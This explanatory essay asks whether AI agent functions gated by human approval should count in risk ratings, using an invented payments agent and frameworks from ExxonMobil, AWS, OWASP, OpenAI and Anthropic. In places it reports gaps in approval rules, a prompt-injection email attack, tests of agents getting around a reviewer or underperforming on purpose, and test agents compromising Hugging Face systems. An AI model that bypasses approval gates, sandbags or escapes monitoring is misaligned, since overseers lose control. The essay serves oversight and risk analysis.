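# Whether AI capabilities that need human approval count in risk ratings

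## What an approval gate is and what a risk rating measures

An approval gate is a step at which a person must agree before an AI system's action takes effect. Companies use these gates for AI agents, which are software systems that use one or more AI models to act through tools as well as produce text. For example, an accounts agent at a mid-sized company might read supplier invoices, then draft and send about 400 payments a month, with a clerk confirming each one before the money leaves. When an invoice exceeds the payment limit in the company's banking software, about twice a year, the agent lifts the limit once a manager has approved. Comparable products are already on the market. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet through which agents complete purchases with the user's approval and a security check every time.

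A risk rating measures how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm is. To produce one, an assessor needs a capability profile, which lists the functions and abilities counted as present in the system. For the accounts agent, the assessor must decide whether to list sending payments, which always requires the clerk's approval, and lifting the payment limit, which happens twice a year and requires a manager's approval. If the profile leaves out both, the assessor is rating a program that reads invoices and fills in forms, rather than one that can move the company's money and change the limit on how much it may move.

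### Capability, permission and risk

A function is a kind of action that developers have built and connected a system to perform. Sending payments is a function of the accounts agent, and it is a gated function because it takes effect only after an approval gate. Capability is what a model or system can do when limited only by its own ability. Permission is what the operator allows it to do in a given deployment, and on what conditions.

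People easily confuse capability with permission. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, calls this a category error, because a robot that is able to administer medication does not necessarily have the authority to do so in a clinic. Moving the robot to another building can change what it is authorized to do without changing what it is able to do. Likewise, the accounts agent is just as able to pay a supplier after the company assigns a clerk to approve its payments.

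Lecture slides from UT Austin divide permission into two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. If the company cuts the agent's connection to the bank, it changes what the agent can touch and removes the payment function. If it adds a clerk to approve payments, the connection remains, and the only change is that the agent must ask before paying. Much of the disagreement over gated functions is about whether a rating should treat these two changes alike.

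Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that having both the ability and the access to take an action does not justify taking it. An employee who is able and authorised to make a payment may still hold back because something about the invoice looks wrong. Organisations have always relied on that restraint, some of which comes from the fear of losing one's job. Software agents do not inherently have it. Shajari argues that some of the old controls can be adapted for agents. For instance, separation of duties can become independent approval. On this view, the clerk's confirmation replaces part of the judgment that the company used to get from the person who made the payments.

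An approval gate is one kind of mitigation, meaning any measure that lowers the likelihood or the size of a harm. Inherent risk is the risk before an assessor gives credit for mitigations, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that 4 of the 400 payments the agent drafts each month are wrong or fraudulent, and that each would cost the company $5,000. Without the clerk the expected loss is 4 × $5,000 = $20,000 a month. Suppose also that the clerk stops three bad payments in four. That share is the clerk's catch rate, here 75%, and the calculation becomes:

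residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − catch rate) = $20,000 × 0.25 = $5,000 a month.

Both figures describe the same agent in the same month. Only the smaller one will appear in the company's books, so the larger has to come from testing or estimation. An assessor can also make the mistake of double counting, which means crediting the same gate in two or more parts of one score. For example, an assessor double counts the clerk by leaving "can send payments" out of the agent's profile because of the clerk, and then lowering the likelihood of a bad payment for the same reason.

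The limit-lifting function fits this scheme less neatly. Lifting a limit costs nothing in itself, but the limit is a mitigation that caps the size of any single mistake, so lifting it switches off one of the company's safeguards. The agent uses this function rarely or only in emergencies, whereas it pays invoices routinely. Counting how often the agent uses each function would make limit-lifting look negligible, although a bad payment made just after a limit is lifted could be many times larger than any other.

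### Rating a model and rating a deployed system

A model is the trained network, and a deployed system is that model together with its tools, instructions, permissions and the people around it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call the surrounding software a harness, and observe that the same base agent can run under different policies in different deployments with no change to the model. Approval gates are part of the harness. A rating of the model alone therefore can't give credit for human approval, but anyone rating the deployed system has to decide how to treat it.

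Developers do test models without the safeguards that surround them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports disallowed-content evaluations of the model without system-level safeguards, to check its underlying behaviour. This comes close to measuring inherent risk, though the model's own safety training is still in place. An agent that works under human control can be assessed in a similar way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places an energy company's AI assistant at C3, "Junior Operator", on its capability scale because of how the assistant plans, queries databases and calls tools, even though a human makes the decisions.

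Published ratings of whole systems are scarce. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found system cards specific to the agent, rather than its underlying model, for only four, and no internal safety results for 25. A company that wants to rate its accounts agent will probably start with a document about the model and have to work out for itself how the bank connection, the limit and the clerk affect the risk.

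### How oversight steps differ

Zhou and colleagues describe three common patterns of human oversight. In pre-execution approval, the agent stops before a consequential action and waits for approval, as the accounts agent does before each payment. In post-execution review, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work is committed or continues. With an escalation trigger, the agent runs on its own until it detects a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence in its output, then stops and waits for a human.

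The patterns protect the company differently. Review afterwards works well for a draft report, which the agent can rewrite, but badly for a bank transfer, where the reviewer may have to try to get the money back. An escalation trigger depends on its signal to detect risky cases, so a fraudulent invoice for an ordinary amount that appears to come from a familiar supplier may never reach a person. Strictly speaking, only a step that comes before the effect is an approval gate. An escalation trigger creates such a gate only for the cases it picks out.

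An approval given before an action can be out of date by the time the action happens. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that is authorized and then waits in a queue. Conditions change and the agent's trading limit shrinks, but the system still executes the order based on the old approval. The same can happen with invoices if the clerk confirms a payment on Monday, someone changes the supplier's bank details on Tuesday, and the payment goes out on Wednesday. Shajari proposes a check immediately before the action takes effect, which rejects outdated approvals. So far, the evidence for this check comes only from controlled tests with a simulated broker.

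Approval gates also differ in what makes the agent stop. In some systems, ordinary software holds back the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that deny an action, ask the user about it or allow it, and the program checks them in that order. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the program allows.

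In other systems, the gate works only if the model requests approval. OpenAI's 2025 system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent, said the aim was for the model to request confirmation before submitting a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI now tests for this behaviour. On its tests of user confirmation during computer use, the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.93 or 0.94 for confirmations in general. If 0.98 means that the model requested confirmation in 98 cases out of 100, and if the accounts agent did no better, eight of its 400 monthly payments would go out without a human seeing them.

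How often a model asks the user questions can also change when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI's developer guide describes the later GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. That is a change towards caution, but another version could ask less often even if the customer changes no settings.

Software enforcement is stronger, but it also has gaps. Anthropic warns that a rule about a shell command matches the command's text, so the same program invoked in a different form can get past it. Users can also tell Claude Code not to ask again about a given command, or turn on a mode that skips the prompts. For the accounts agent, an assessor should find out what would have to fail for a payment to go out without the clerk's approval. A single model error is enough if the only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions,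 but much more would have to go wrong if the bank's software refuses any transfer that lacks the clerk's credentials.

### Cannot finish, or may not

A person may be involved in a system's work to correct its mistakes or to authorize its actions, and the two can look the same from outside. Suppose there are two versions of the accounts agent. One misreads account numbers so often that the clerk has to correct a third of its drafts. The other gets nearly everything right but cannot release a payment until the clerk approves it. A monthly summary would show 400 payments and 400 interventions by a clerk for both. Without the clerk, the weaker agent would start sending money to the wrong accounts, while the stronger one, if it no longer needed approval, would carry on much as before.

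The clerk supplies an ability that the weaker agent lacks, but holds back the effect of an ability that the stronger agent has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have broad permissions and perform poorly on long tasks, or be highly capable and work under close supervision. The less able agent may be worse at deliberate fraud but more likely to lose money by accident, so it is not necessarily the safer one to leave alone.

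Researchers use the word "autonomy" both for what an agent can do without human help and for what it is allowed to do without human involvement, which makes the distinction harder to see. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), an agent's autonomy is the most complex task it can complete from end to end without human help, above a set success rate. By that measure, the weaker accounts agent has low autonomy and the stronger one has high autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and hold that developers can set it separately from capability. By that measure, both agents could have the same level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the same levels for regulated settings, adds that low autonomy in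 high-stakes work is often a deliberate choice rather than a deficiency.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test that can tell the two agents apart. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involved. If it misses the required success rate, a user on standby begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting, then with increasingly substantial advice until the agent passes. The stronger accounts agent would pass unaided with its gate switched off, or with approvals alone if the gate stayed on. The weaker one would need someone to correct its account numbers. The test is in some tension with their own definition, because the least help an agent needs is closer to a fact about its ability than to a design decision, though this is arguably an advantage for a risk rating.

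### The five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the accounts agent.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Accounts agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The clerk opens an invoice and asks the agent to fill in the payment form |
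| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any point | The clerk handles disputed invoices, the agent handles the rest, and the clerk can edit any draft |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | The agent runs the monthly cycle and asks which suppliers to pay first |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action | The agent pays small invoices alone and stops for large ones |
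| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | The agent pays everything |

An agent that needs approval can fall near either end of Feng and colleagues' scale. The controls they require at L1 include "invocation or approval before actions", but at L4 they require approval only for "consequential actions". The accounts agent has features of both levels. The clerk confirms every payment, which resembles L1, but the agent does all the reading, planning and drafting, and the clerk only says yes or no, as an approver does at L4. The agent's level depends on whether an ordinary supplier payment counts as consequential, and Feng and colleagues list the detection of consequential actions as an open problem for L4 agents.

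Other scales set the boundary differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several in *Defining AI Agents*, including a four-level scale from the OECD. Its second-lowest level covers any system that suggests an action and proceeds only if a human approves. The accounts agent clearly fits that level, however much of the planning it does.

Products rarely stay at one level. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4, depending on the task. They also found that browser agents tend to ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in and paying, while some coding agents ask before editing files or running commands. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A single number for a whole product would hide whether the agent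 needs approval to spend the user's money.

The levels describe who takes part in an action, not how much damage the action could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that try to earn money. The L5 agent succeeds alone and the L4 agent does not, so a safety framework that tests for unaided success may class the L4 agent as safer. But if a user can enable the L4 agent to succeed "with a simple approval", they write, the risks of both agents are similar.

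## The case for counting a gated function in full

One position is that an assessor should record everything a system can do, and separately decide and record what it may do. The accounts agent's profile would list sending payments and lifting the payment limit, just as it would if the agent needed nobody's approval. The requirements for approval by the clerk and the manager would go in a second record, of permissions and safeguards. Supporters of this position accept that the clerk makes the agent safer, but they object to describing the agent as unable to send payments merely because a clerk has to agree first.

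Companies already separate ability from permission when managing their staff. *Separating Capability from Permission* points out that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval to do it. *ARC*, the robotics proposal, likewise limits each permission to one robot, one type of task and one site.

### Capability levels and permission levels

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, sets out a procedure that gives each system two separate ratings, a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5.

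| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend actions, which people then carry out |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision |
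| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Act within policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps permission, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they lower the permission level one step at a time until it is. If the risk is still too high at A1, ExxonMobil does not deploy the system and the developers have to redesign it. To judge the risk, the company uses questionnaires from its existing review process for other kinds of AI.

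The accounts agent would probably be a C3 system, because it plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define. With the clerk approving every payment, it would run at A3. If the company found that too risky, it could move the agent down to A2, where the agent would recommend payments and the clerk would enter them in the banking software. The agent would still be rated C3.

The A levels don't show exactly whether an agent needs the clerk's approval, though. A3 covers agents that need approval to act, but also agents that act without it if people can reverse the action or another safeguard limits the damage. The company could replace the clerk with a reliable way of recalling payments and stay at A3. A company that used this framework would also have to record which actions need approval.

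### Two systems that run below their capability

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed one level below the ceiling. The first finds and repairs data gaps in a platform that handles live drilling data. When someone requests this, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents, which locate the gap, look for the cause in the logs and start a repair job. The whole system is rated C4, although each specialised agent is C3 by itself, because the agents together can plan and complete the work when given a goal.

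Rating the whole system matters for gated functions too. If the company split the accounts agent into one agent that drafts payments and another that sends them, the two together could still pay suppliers, but an assessor who looked only at the drafting agent would miss that.

ExxonMobil runs the data system at A3. An unchecked repair could corrupt other data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power, so a supervisor approves consequential repairs. The company let the system act because people can check its output against reliable data and reverse its repairs. Each specialised agent also reasons only three or four steps at a time, which suits the models' current limits.

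The second system, the C3 assistant mentioned earlier, advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It runs at A2, so it only makes recommendations. Nobody can check its answers against an independent source of truth, and interpreting them often takes engineering judgement. Engineers also can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

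In both cases the company considered what would happen if the system made a mistake and whether anyone could reverse it. Only the data system clearly has a gated function, because it can start repair jobs but needs the supervisor's approval for the consequential ones. The oil-field adviser doesn't act on physical or production systems, so its lower permission level reflects a missing function more than a gate.

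Zheng and colleagues regard the two deployments as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively. However, they report no error or incident rates and do not compare these systems with ones that reviewers rated in another way. The examples show only that a large company can use the scheme.

### How leaving out a function can remove its gate

The main practical argument for counting gated functions is that leaving them out can undermine the gate itself. Suppose the company requires human approval for every action of a high-risk system, but only an occasional spot check for a low-risk one. The accounts agent could then lose its clerk in five steps:

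1. The assessor leaves sending payments out of the agent's profile, because the agent can't pay anyone without the clerk.
2. The agent now looks like a program that reads invoices and fills in forms, so its risk rating falls to low.
3. Company policy does not require approval for low-risk systems.
4. A manager who wants to save the clerk's time drops the confirmation step, as the policy allows.
5. The agent pays 400 invoices a month with nobody checking them, and the risk that the assessor left out has returned.

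With the invented figures used earlier, the expected loss rises from $5,000 to $20,000 a month, although the manager has broken no rule. The reasoning is circular. The manager used the low rating to justify doing without the gate, but the assessor had given that rating because of the gate.

This happens only if two conditions hold. The first is that the rating determines which safeguards the company needs, as many ratings do. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, classifies agents to help customers decide how rigorous their controls should be. The second is that nobody re-rates the agent when the clerk's step is removed. If the company reassessed it that day, the rating would rise and the policy would require a clerk again. If it reviewed its systems once a year, it could lose an extra $15,000 a month until the next review.

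Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a rule that would break the circle at the first step. In this method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, the assessor lists the actions the system can cause and classifies the list by the harm that could follow. That classification "is not lowered because a control exists". The accounts agent would keep its high classification, and the stricter requirements that come with it, with or without the clerk.

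Financial auditors similarly have to assess inherent risk and control risk separately, according to *ISA 315 (Revised 2019), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement*, an implementation guide from New Zealand's External Reporting Board. Under the guide, if an auditor doesn't plan to test whether a company's controls work, the risk of a material misstatement is the same as the inherent risk. By that standard, the accounts agent's risk would stay at $20,000 a month until someone tested whether the clerk was an effective control.

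Boeing's hazard assessments for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise a flight control problem and respond to it in a certain way. After the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' responses had not matched those assumptions. A clerk approving an invoice has much more time than a pilot in an emergency, so the crashes are little evidence of how well the clerk will perform. But they show why an assessor should state an assumption about human behaviour openly so that others can test it, instead of building it into the hazard rating.

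### Access and approval on a single scale

Some classifications combine what an agent can do with how much approval it needs. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, defines the two separately. "Agency" is the range of actions a system is able and permitted to take, and "autonomy" is how far it acts without human intervention. AWS notes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But its matrix has only four classes, called scopes, and agency and autonomy rise together from each scope to the next.

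AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent only looks for free times. In Scope 2 it can send the invitation, but only after the user agrees. In Scope 3 the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back. In Scope 4 the agent learns from a summary of a video call that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without being asked.

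Huang (2025) argues in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* that this single scale confuses read and write access with human oversight. An agent that can change data but needs approval each time poses different risks from one that can only read data but runs continuously without supervision. Huang proposes a three-by-three grid that classifies agents by access (read, write or both) and independence (low, medium or high). The accounts agent would have read and write access and low independence. Removing the clerk would raise its independence without changing its access.

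The criticism applies less strongly to agents like the accounts agent, which fit Scope 2 fairly well because AWS created that scope for systems that can make changes with human approval. A read-only agent that monitors millions of transactions on its own initiative is harder to place, since Scope 1 agents act only when a person starts them and Scope 4 agents have extensive access. The matrix also labels every Scope 2 agent as having "limited" agency, so an agent that can send a meeting invitation and one that can empty a bank account would get the same label if both needed approval.

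Huang considers a read-only fraud detector with high independence less risky than a write-only agent that needs approval for everything. Yet Huang's own scheme reverses that order when it multiplies the rating for what a system can do by the rating for its independence, giving the fraud detector 3 and the write-only agent 2. The approval requirement lowers the agent's combined score, which again obscures part of what the agent can do.

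However, AWS's matrix contains an answer to the circularity argument. The controls it lists for Scope 2 include enforcing the approval step, so a system in that class has to keep its gate. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI for public sector* also places a system in Scope 3 or higher if it can make any change without a person approving that specific action. Under this test, the company could not drop the clerk and leave the agent in Scope 2. If the agent could update suppliers' records without asking, it would already be in Scope 3, even with a clerk approving every payment.

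A lower rating therefore avoids the circularity problem if it explicitly depends on the gate and lapses when the gate is removed. This weakens the case for requiring assessors to always ignore the gate when they classify a system. They would still need a record of the gated function, though, because otherwise nobody would know what the gate was meant to restrict.

### Whether the position gives safeguards enough credit

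An obvious objection is that a company wants to know the risk it actually faces. *Belief at Risk* (2026), which proposes a statistical measure of the risk from AI agents, argues that companies rarely deploy agents without safeguards, so the risk that remains after human approval and other controls matters most to a risk manager. The paper estimates a control's effectiveness by comparing incidents with and without the control, which gives a figure much like the clerk's catch rate. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness is 80%.

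The two approaches are more compatible than they first appear. To work out that figure, a company has to know or estimate how many incidents would happen without approval, so it must consider what the agent could do without the gate. An assessor who left payments out of the profile would have no baseline for the comparison. ExxonMobil's procedure also credits oversight. Its reviewers keep the capability rating unchanged and judge whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level with that level's approvals in place.

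Srivastava counts a safeguard as reducing the residual risk only if there is evidence for it. The four levels of assurance, from lowest to highest, are that the safeguard exists, that someone has reviewed its design, that tests have shown it meets a target set in advance, and that an independent party has verified those results. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the safeguard must reach at least the third level to count.

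For the accounts agent, the company could plant fraudulent invoices among the real ones and see whether the clerk stops them. If the clerk caught all of 29 planted invoices, the company could say with 95% confidence that the clerk misses fewer than 10%. To say the same for 1%, the company would need the clerk to catch 299 out of 299. The calculation assumes that each planted invoice is an independent test and that, as a group, they resemble the bad invoices the clerk would normally see. Srivastava's method is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

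### Whether every agent would look dangerous

A second objection is that nearly every useful agent can do something harmful, so a rating that counts all its functions in full might put nearly every agent in the top category. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its scheme, which is unrelated to the robotics proposal of the same name, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve aspects of risk, including human oversight and the agent's authority to act. A score of 3 on any aspect puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

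The accounts agent would score 1 for oversight, because a person approves every action that matters, and 3 for its authority to act, because it executes transactions. That 3 would make it high-risk however good the clerk was. When Liu and colleagues applied their scheme to typical examples of seven kinds of agent, four were high-risk, three were medium-risk and none were low-risk. Even a tool that suggests code for a programmer to accept was medium-risk. High-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring and approval from the board, so rating too many agents high-risk could be expensive.

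Liu and colleagues reply that no number of low-risk features should offset one high-risk feature. They also expect that flagging a serious risk early will help developers design safeguards for it. This is a good reason not to average a high risk with low ones. But a top tier that includes most agents does little to help a company decide which ones need attention first.

Their examples also show how easily an assessor can overlook a function. The rubric gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. Yet the example for transaction agents, a category that includes automated trading, scores only 1 for authority to act. A 3 would have raised its rating from medium-risk to high-risk.

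A better reply to the objection is that an assessor can count a function without treating every function as equally harmful. Under Srivastava's method, the most demanding rules apply only when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. The meeting agent's profile would include sending invitations, but the agent would still have a low rating because an unwanted invitation does little damage. Srivastava also judges inherent risk by the authority the organisation intends the system to have, so the accounts agent would be rated as one that pays suppliers, not as one that could do anything with money.

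Counting functions in full is awkward for the accounts agent, though, because if the assessor sets both approvals aside, the agent can raise the payment limit and then make a payment above the old one. The limit then no longer caps the inherent risk, so the assessor would have to base the worst case on the highest limit the agent could set, or on the account balance.

### Gated, disabled and unbuilt functions

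If an assessor must list everything a system can do, the list needs a limit. Almost any agent could send payments if someone connected it to a bank, and a profile that included every such possibility would be useless. The earlier contrast between cutting the bank connection and adding a clerk is a starting point for setting that limit, and Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent's tools and its need for approval.

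OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, gives a more practical version in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It treats unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too much autonomy as separate causes of harm. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in a newer edition of OWASP's list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

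OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that trick the assistant into forwarding private information. The developer could use an extension that only reads email, give the assistant a read-only login, or make the user review each message and press send. Any of these, if effective, would block the attack, but only user review leaves the assistant with a working function for sending mail.

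OWASP also warns about functions that nobody intends to use. A developer may try out an extension, choose a different one and leave the first available to the agent. This suggests that an assessor should look at what is connected, as well as what the company plans to use. For the accounts agent, the line could run as follows:

| State of the payment function | What would have to change before the agent could pay without approval | Treatment in the profile |
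|---|---|---|
| Connected, with the clerk's approval | Someone removes or bypasses the approval step | List it as present and gated |
| Connected, but switched off in the agent's settings | Someone changes a setting | List it as present and disabled |
| Software installed, but the bank login is read-only | The bank or an administrator grants payment rights | Leave it out, but note the installed software |
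| No software or login for payments | Someone builds the connection and obtains the rights | Leave it out |

The second row is the most debatable. A company may reasonably object to a rating that includes a function it has switched off. Whether the function should count depends on who can switch it back on. If the agent or any ordinary user can change the setting, the function can be back in use in one step. The case is closer to the third row if only the bank can change it.

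Broad tools make it harder to tell which functions an agent has. OWASP advises against giving an agent a general tool for running commands when it needs only to save a file, because the same tool can run any other command. An accounts agent with such a tool might be able to write its own payment software, and if it could also find a login with payment rights, it would not need anyone to build the connection. An assessor therefore has to find out which accounts and systems the agent's logins can reach, rather than rely on the developer's list of intended functions.

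## How frontier AI developers rate dangerous capabilities before safeguards

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly assess what a model can do before they assess how much its safeguards reduce the risk. Their policies cover catastrophic harm, such as biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems, so they would not apply to an agent that pays suppliers. But they are the most developed examples of rating capabilities without counting safeguards, and OpenAI has used its policy to rate a model that now runs agents that can shop for users.

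Frontier AI developers' safety policies rely on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. It describes a threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

### What triggers a threshold

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it applied the existing framework to the model it released in September. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July, and that of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April. Developers can also voluntarily follow the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI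 Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | What triggers a threshold | Whether safeguards count | Where human approval fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model reaches a High or Critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Not in the level, but in the later decision to release | One Critical threshold requires ability "without human intervention"; approval can also be a safeguard |
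| Anthropic | The model meets a "capability or usage threshold" in one of four areas | Not in the threshold, but in periodic reports on the remaining risk | Code review is listed as a mitigation |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a critical capability level | Not in the level, which assumes no additional mitigations | An approval step would be one of the mitigations set aside |
| EU Code of Practice | The model reaches a risk tier, which the developer defines mainly by capability | Mainly when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | The level of human oversight is one of the possible sources of risk |

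OpenAI used to let safeguards lower a model's risk score. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the company could deploy a model only if its "post-mitigation score" was medium or below. A dangerous model with good safeguards could therefore receive a medium score. Now such a model keeps its High or Critical label, and OpenAI has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient. The company prepares one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and an internal advisory group reads both, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy.

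The phrase "without human intervention" could refer to ability or to permission. OpenAI's explanation of the threshold describes a model that can find and exploit security flaws "without a person guiding each step", which points to ability. A model that writes working attack code would therefore meet the threshold even if it has to wait for someone to click "approve", but one that needs an engineer to repair its code would not.

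Anthropic's thresholds depend partly on how people use a model. One covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have some capacity for acting independently and deceptively. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at a company that gives it wide access but not at one that uses it to proofread letters. Anthropic lists code review, which checks changes before they take effect, among the measures a developer would probably need after reaching this threshold, so having a reviewer doesn't keep a system below it. The policy doesn't specify that the reviewer must be human.

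Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the same structure. It discusses whether the models have strong covert capabilities separately from reviews of code changes, which it covers under "blocking interventions", but its final ratings take safeguards into account. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the document, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for less novel chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Discovering or closing such a gap changes the remaining risk but not what the model knows about weapons, so a developer that records the two separately has to correct only the record of remaining risk.

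The EU Code gives developers more room to consider oversight early, because they have to examine oversight as a possible source of risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Code, but the framework still puts risk tiers and safety mitigations in separate parts. The Code also calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations.

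### How developers test a model without its safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry body's members usually test models for dangerous abilities. The developer first works with experts to describe a threat, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen or a criminal trying to break into a power company. It then looks for the steps that currently make the attack difficult and tests whether the model can do them or help someone else do them.

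Developers often use "low-refusal" versions of a model to test for dangerous capabilities, because an ordinary model might decline to write an attack program and a tester could mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. Developers may also train the test version further in the skill they are worried about. They give it the tools, instructions and computing time that a realistic attacker could obtain, and check whether it is deliberately underperforming.

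Some tests cover a large part of a cyberattack. In a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), the model may look for unknown software flaws, write programs to exploit them and combine these into a complete attack without human guidance. No one has to confirm each command, because the test is meant to show how far the model can get. For biological threats, developers may instead compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only ordinary online resources.

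If a reviewer had to approve every command, the test could miss most of the model's ability. Suppose breaking into a test server takes ten steps and the reviewer rejects the third. The developer would learn nothing about the last seven steps, and the result would look the same as if the model had got stuck. A reviewer could also make the model look more capable than it is by correcting a mistake.

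The accounts agent poses the same problem. In the earlier example, a tester who counted only the bad payments that got past the clerk would record one of the four. To find all four, the company could connect the agent to a copy of the banking software with no real money in it and let every payment go through.

But a test without an approval step can't show how an agent reacts to being stopped. OpenAI tested this separately for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Each test in *Path to Astra* (2026) began just after an automatic reviewer had denied the agent's action. The agent could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a weakness to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

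In another test, OpenAI left the safeguards running in "observation-only mode", so they did not block the model. A company could test its accounts agent in a similar way. The clerk would mark each payment as good or bad, but the copied banking software would send all of them. The company could then estimate, from one exercise, how much it would lose without the clerk and what share of bad payments the clerk catches. The clerk would have to believe that the decisions counted, or that share might not reflect normal work.

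Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Constantin, it had underestimated the model's abilities. Much as in the circularity argument, a low estimate led to weaker protection, although here no approval gate had caused the low estimate. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost.

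### GPT-6 Astra, from capability finding to release

Astra is a useful example because it also powers Dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working on a user's behalf (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026).

OpenAI first asked whether Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
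- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

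Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The benchmark results came from Astra with the access available under Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Most customers get a more restricted version, so OpenAI rated a version that few of them would be able to use.

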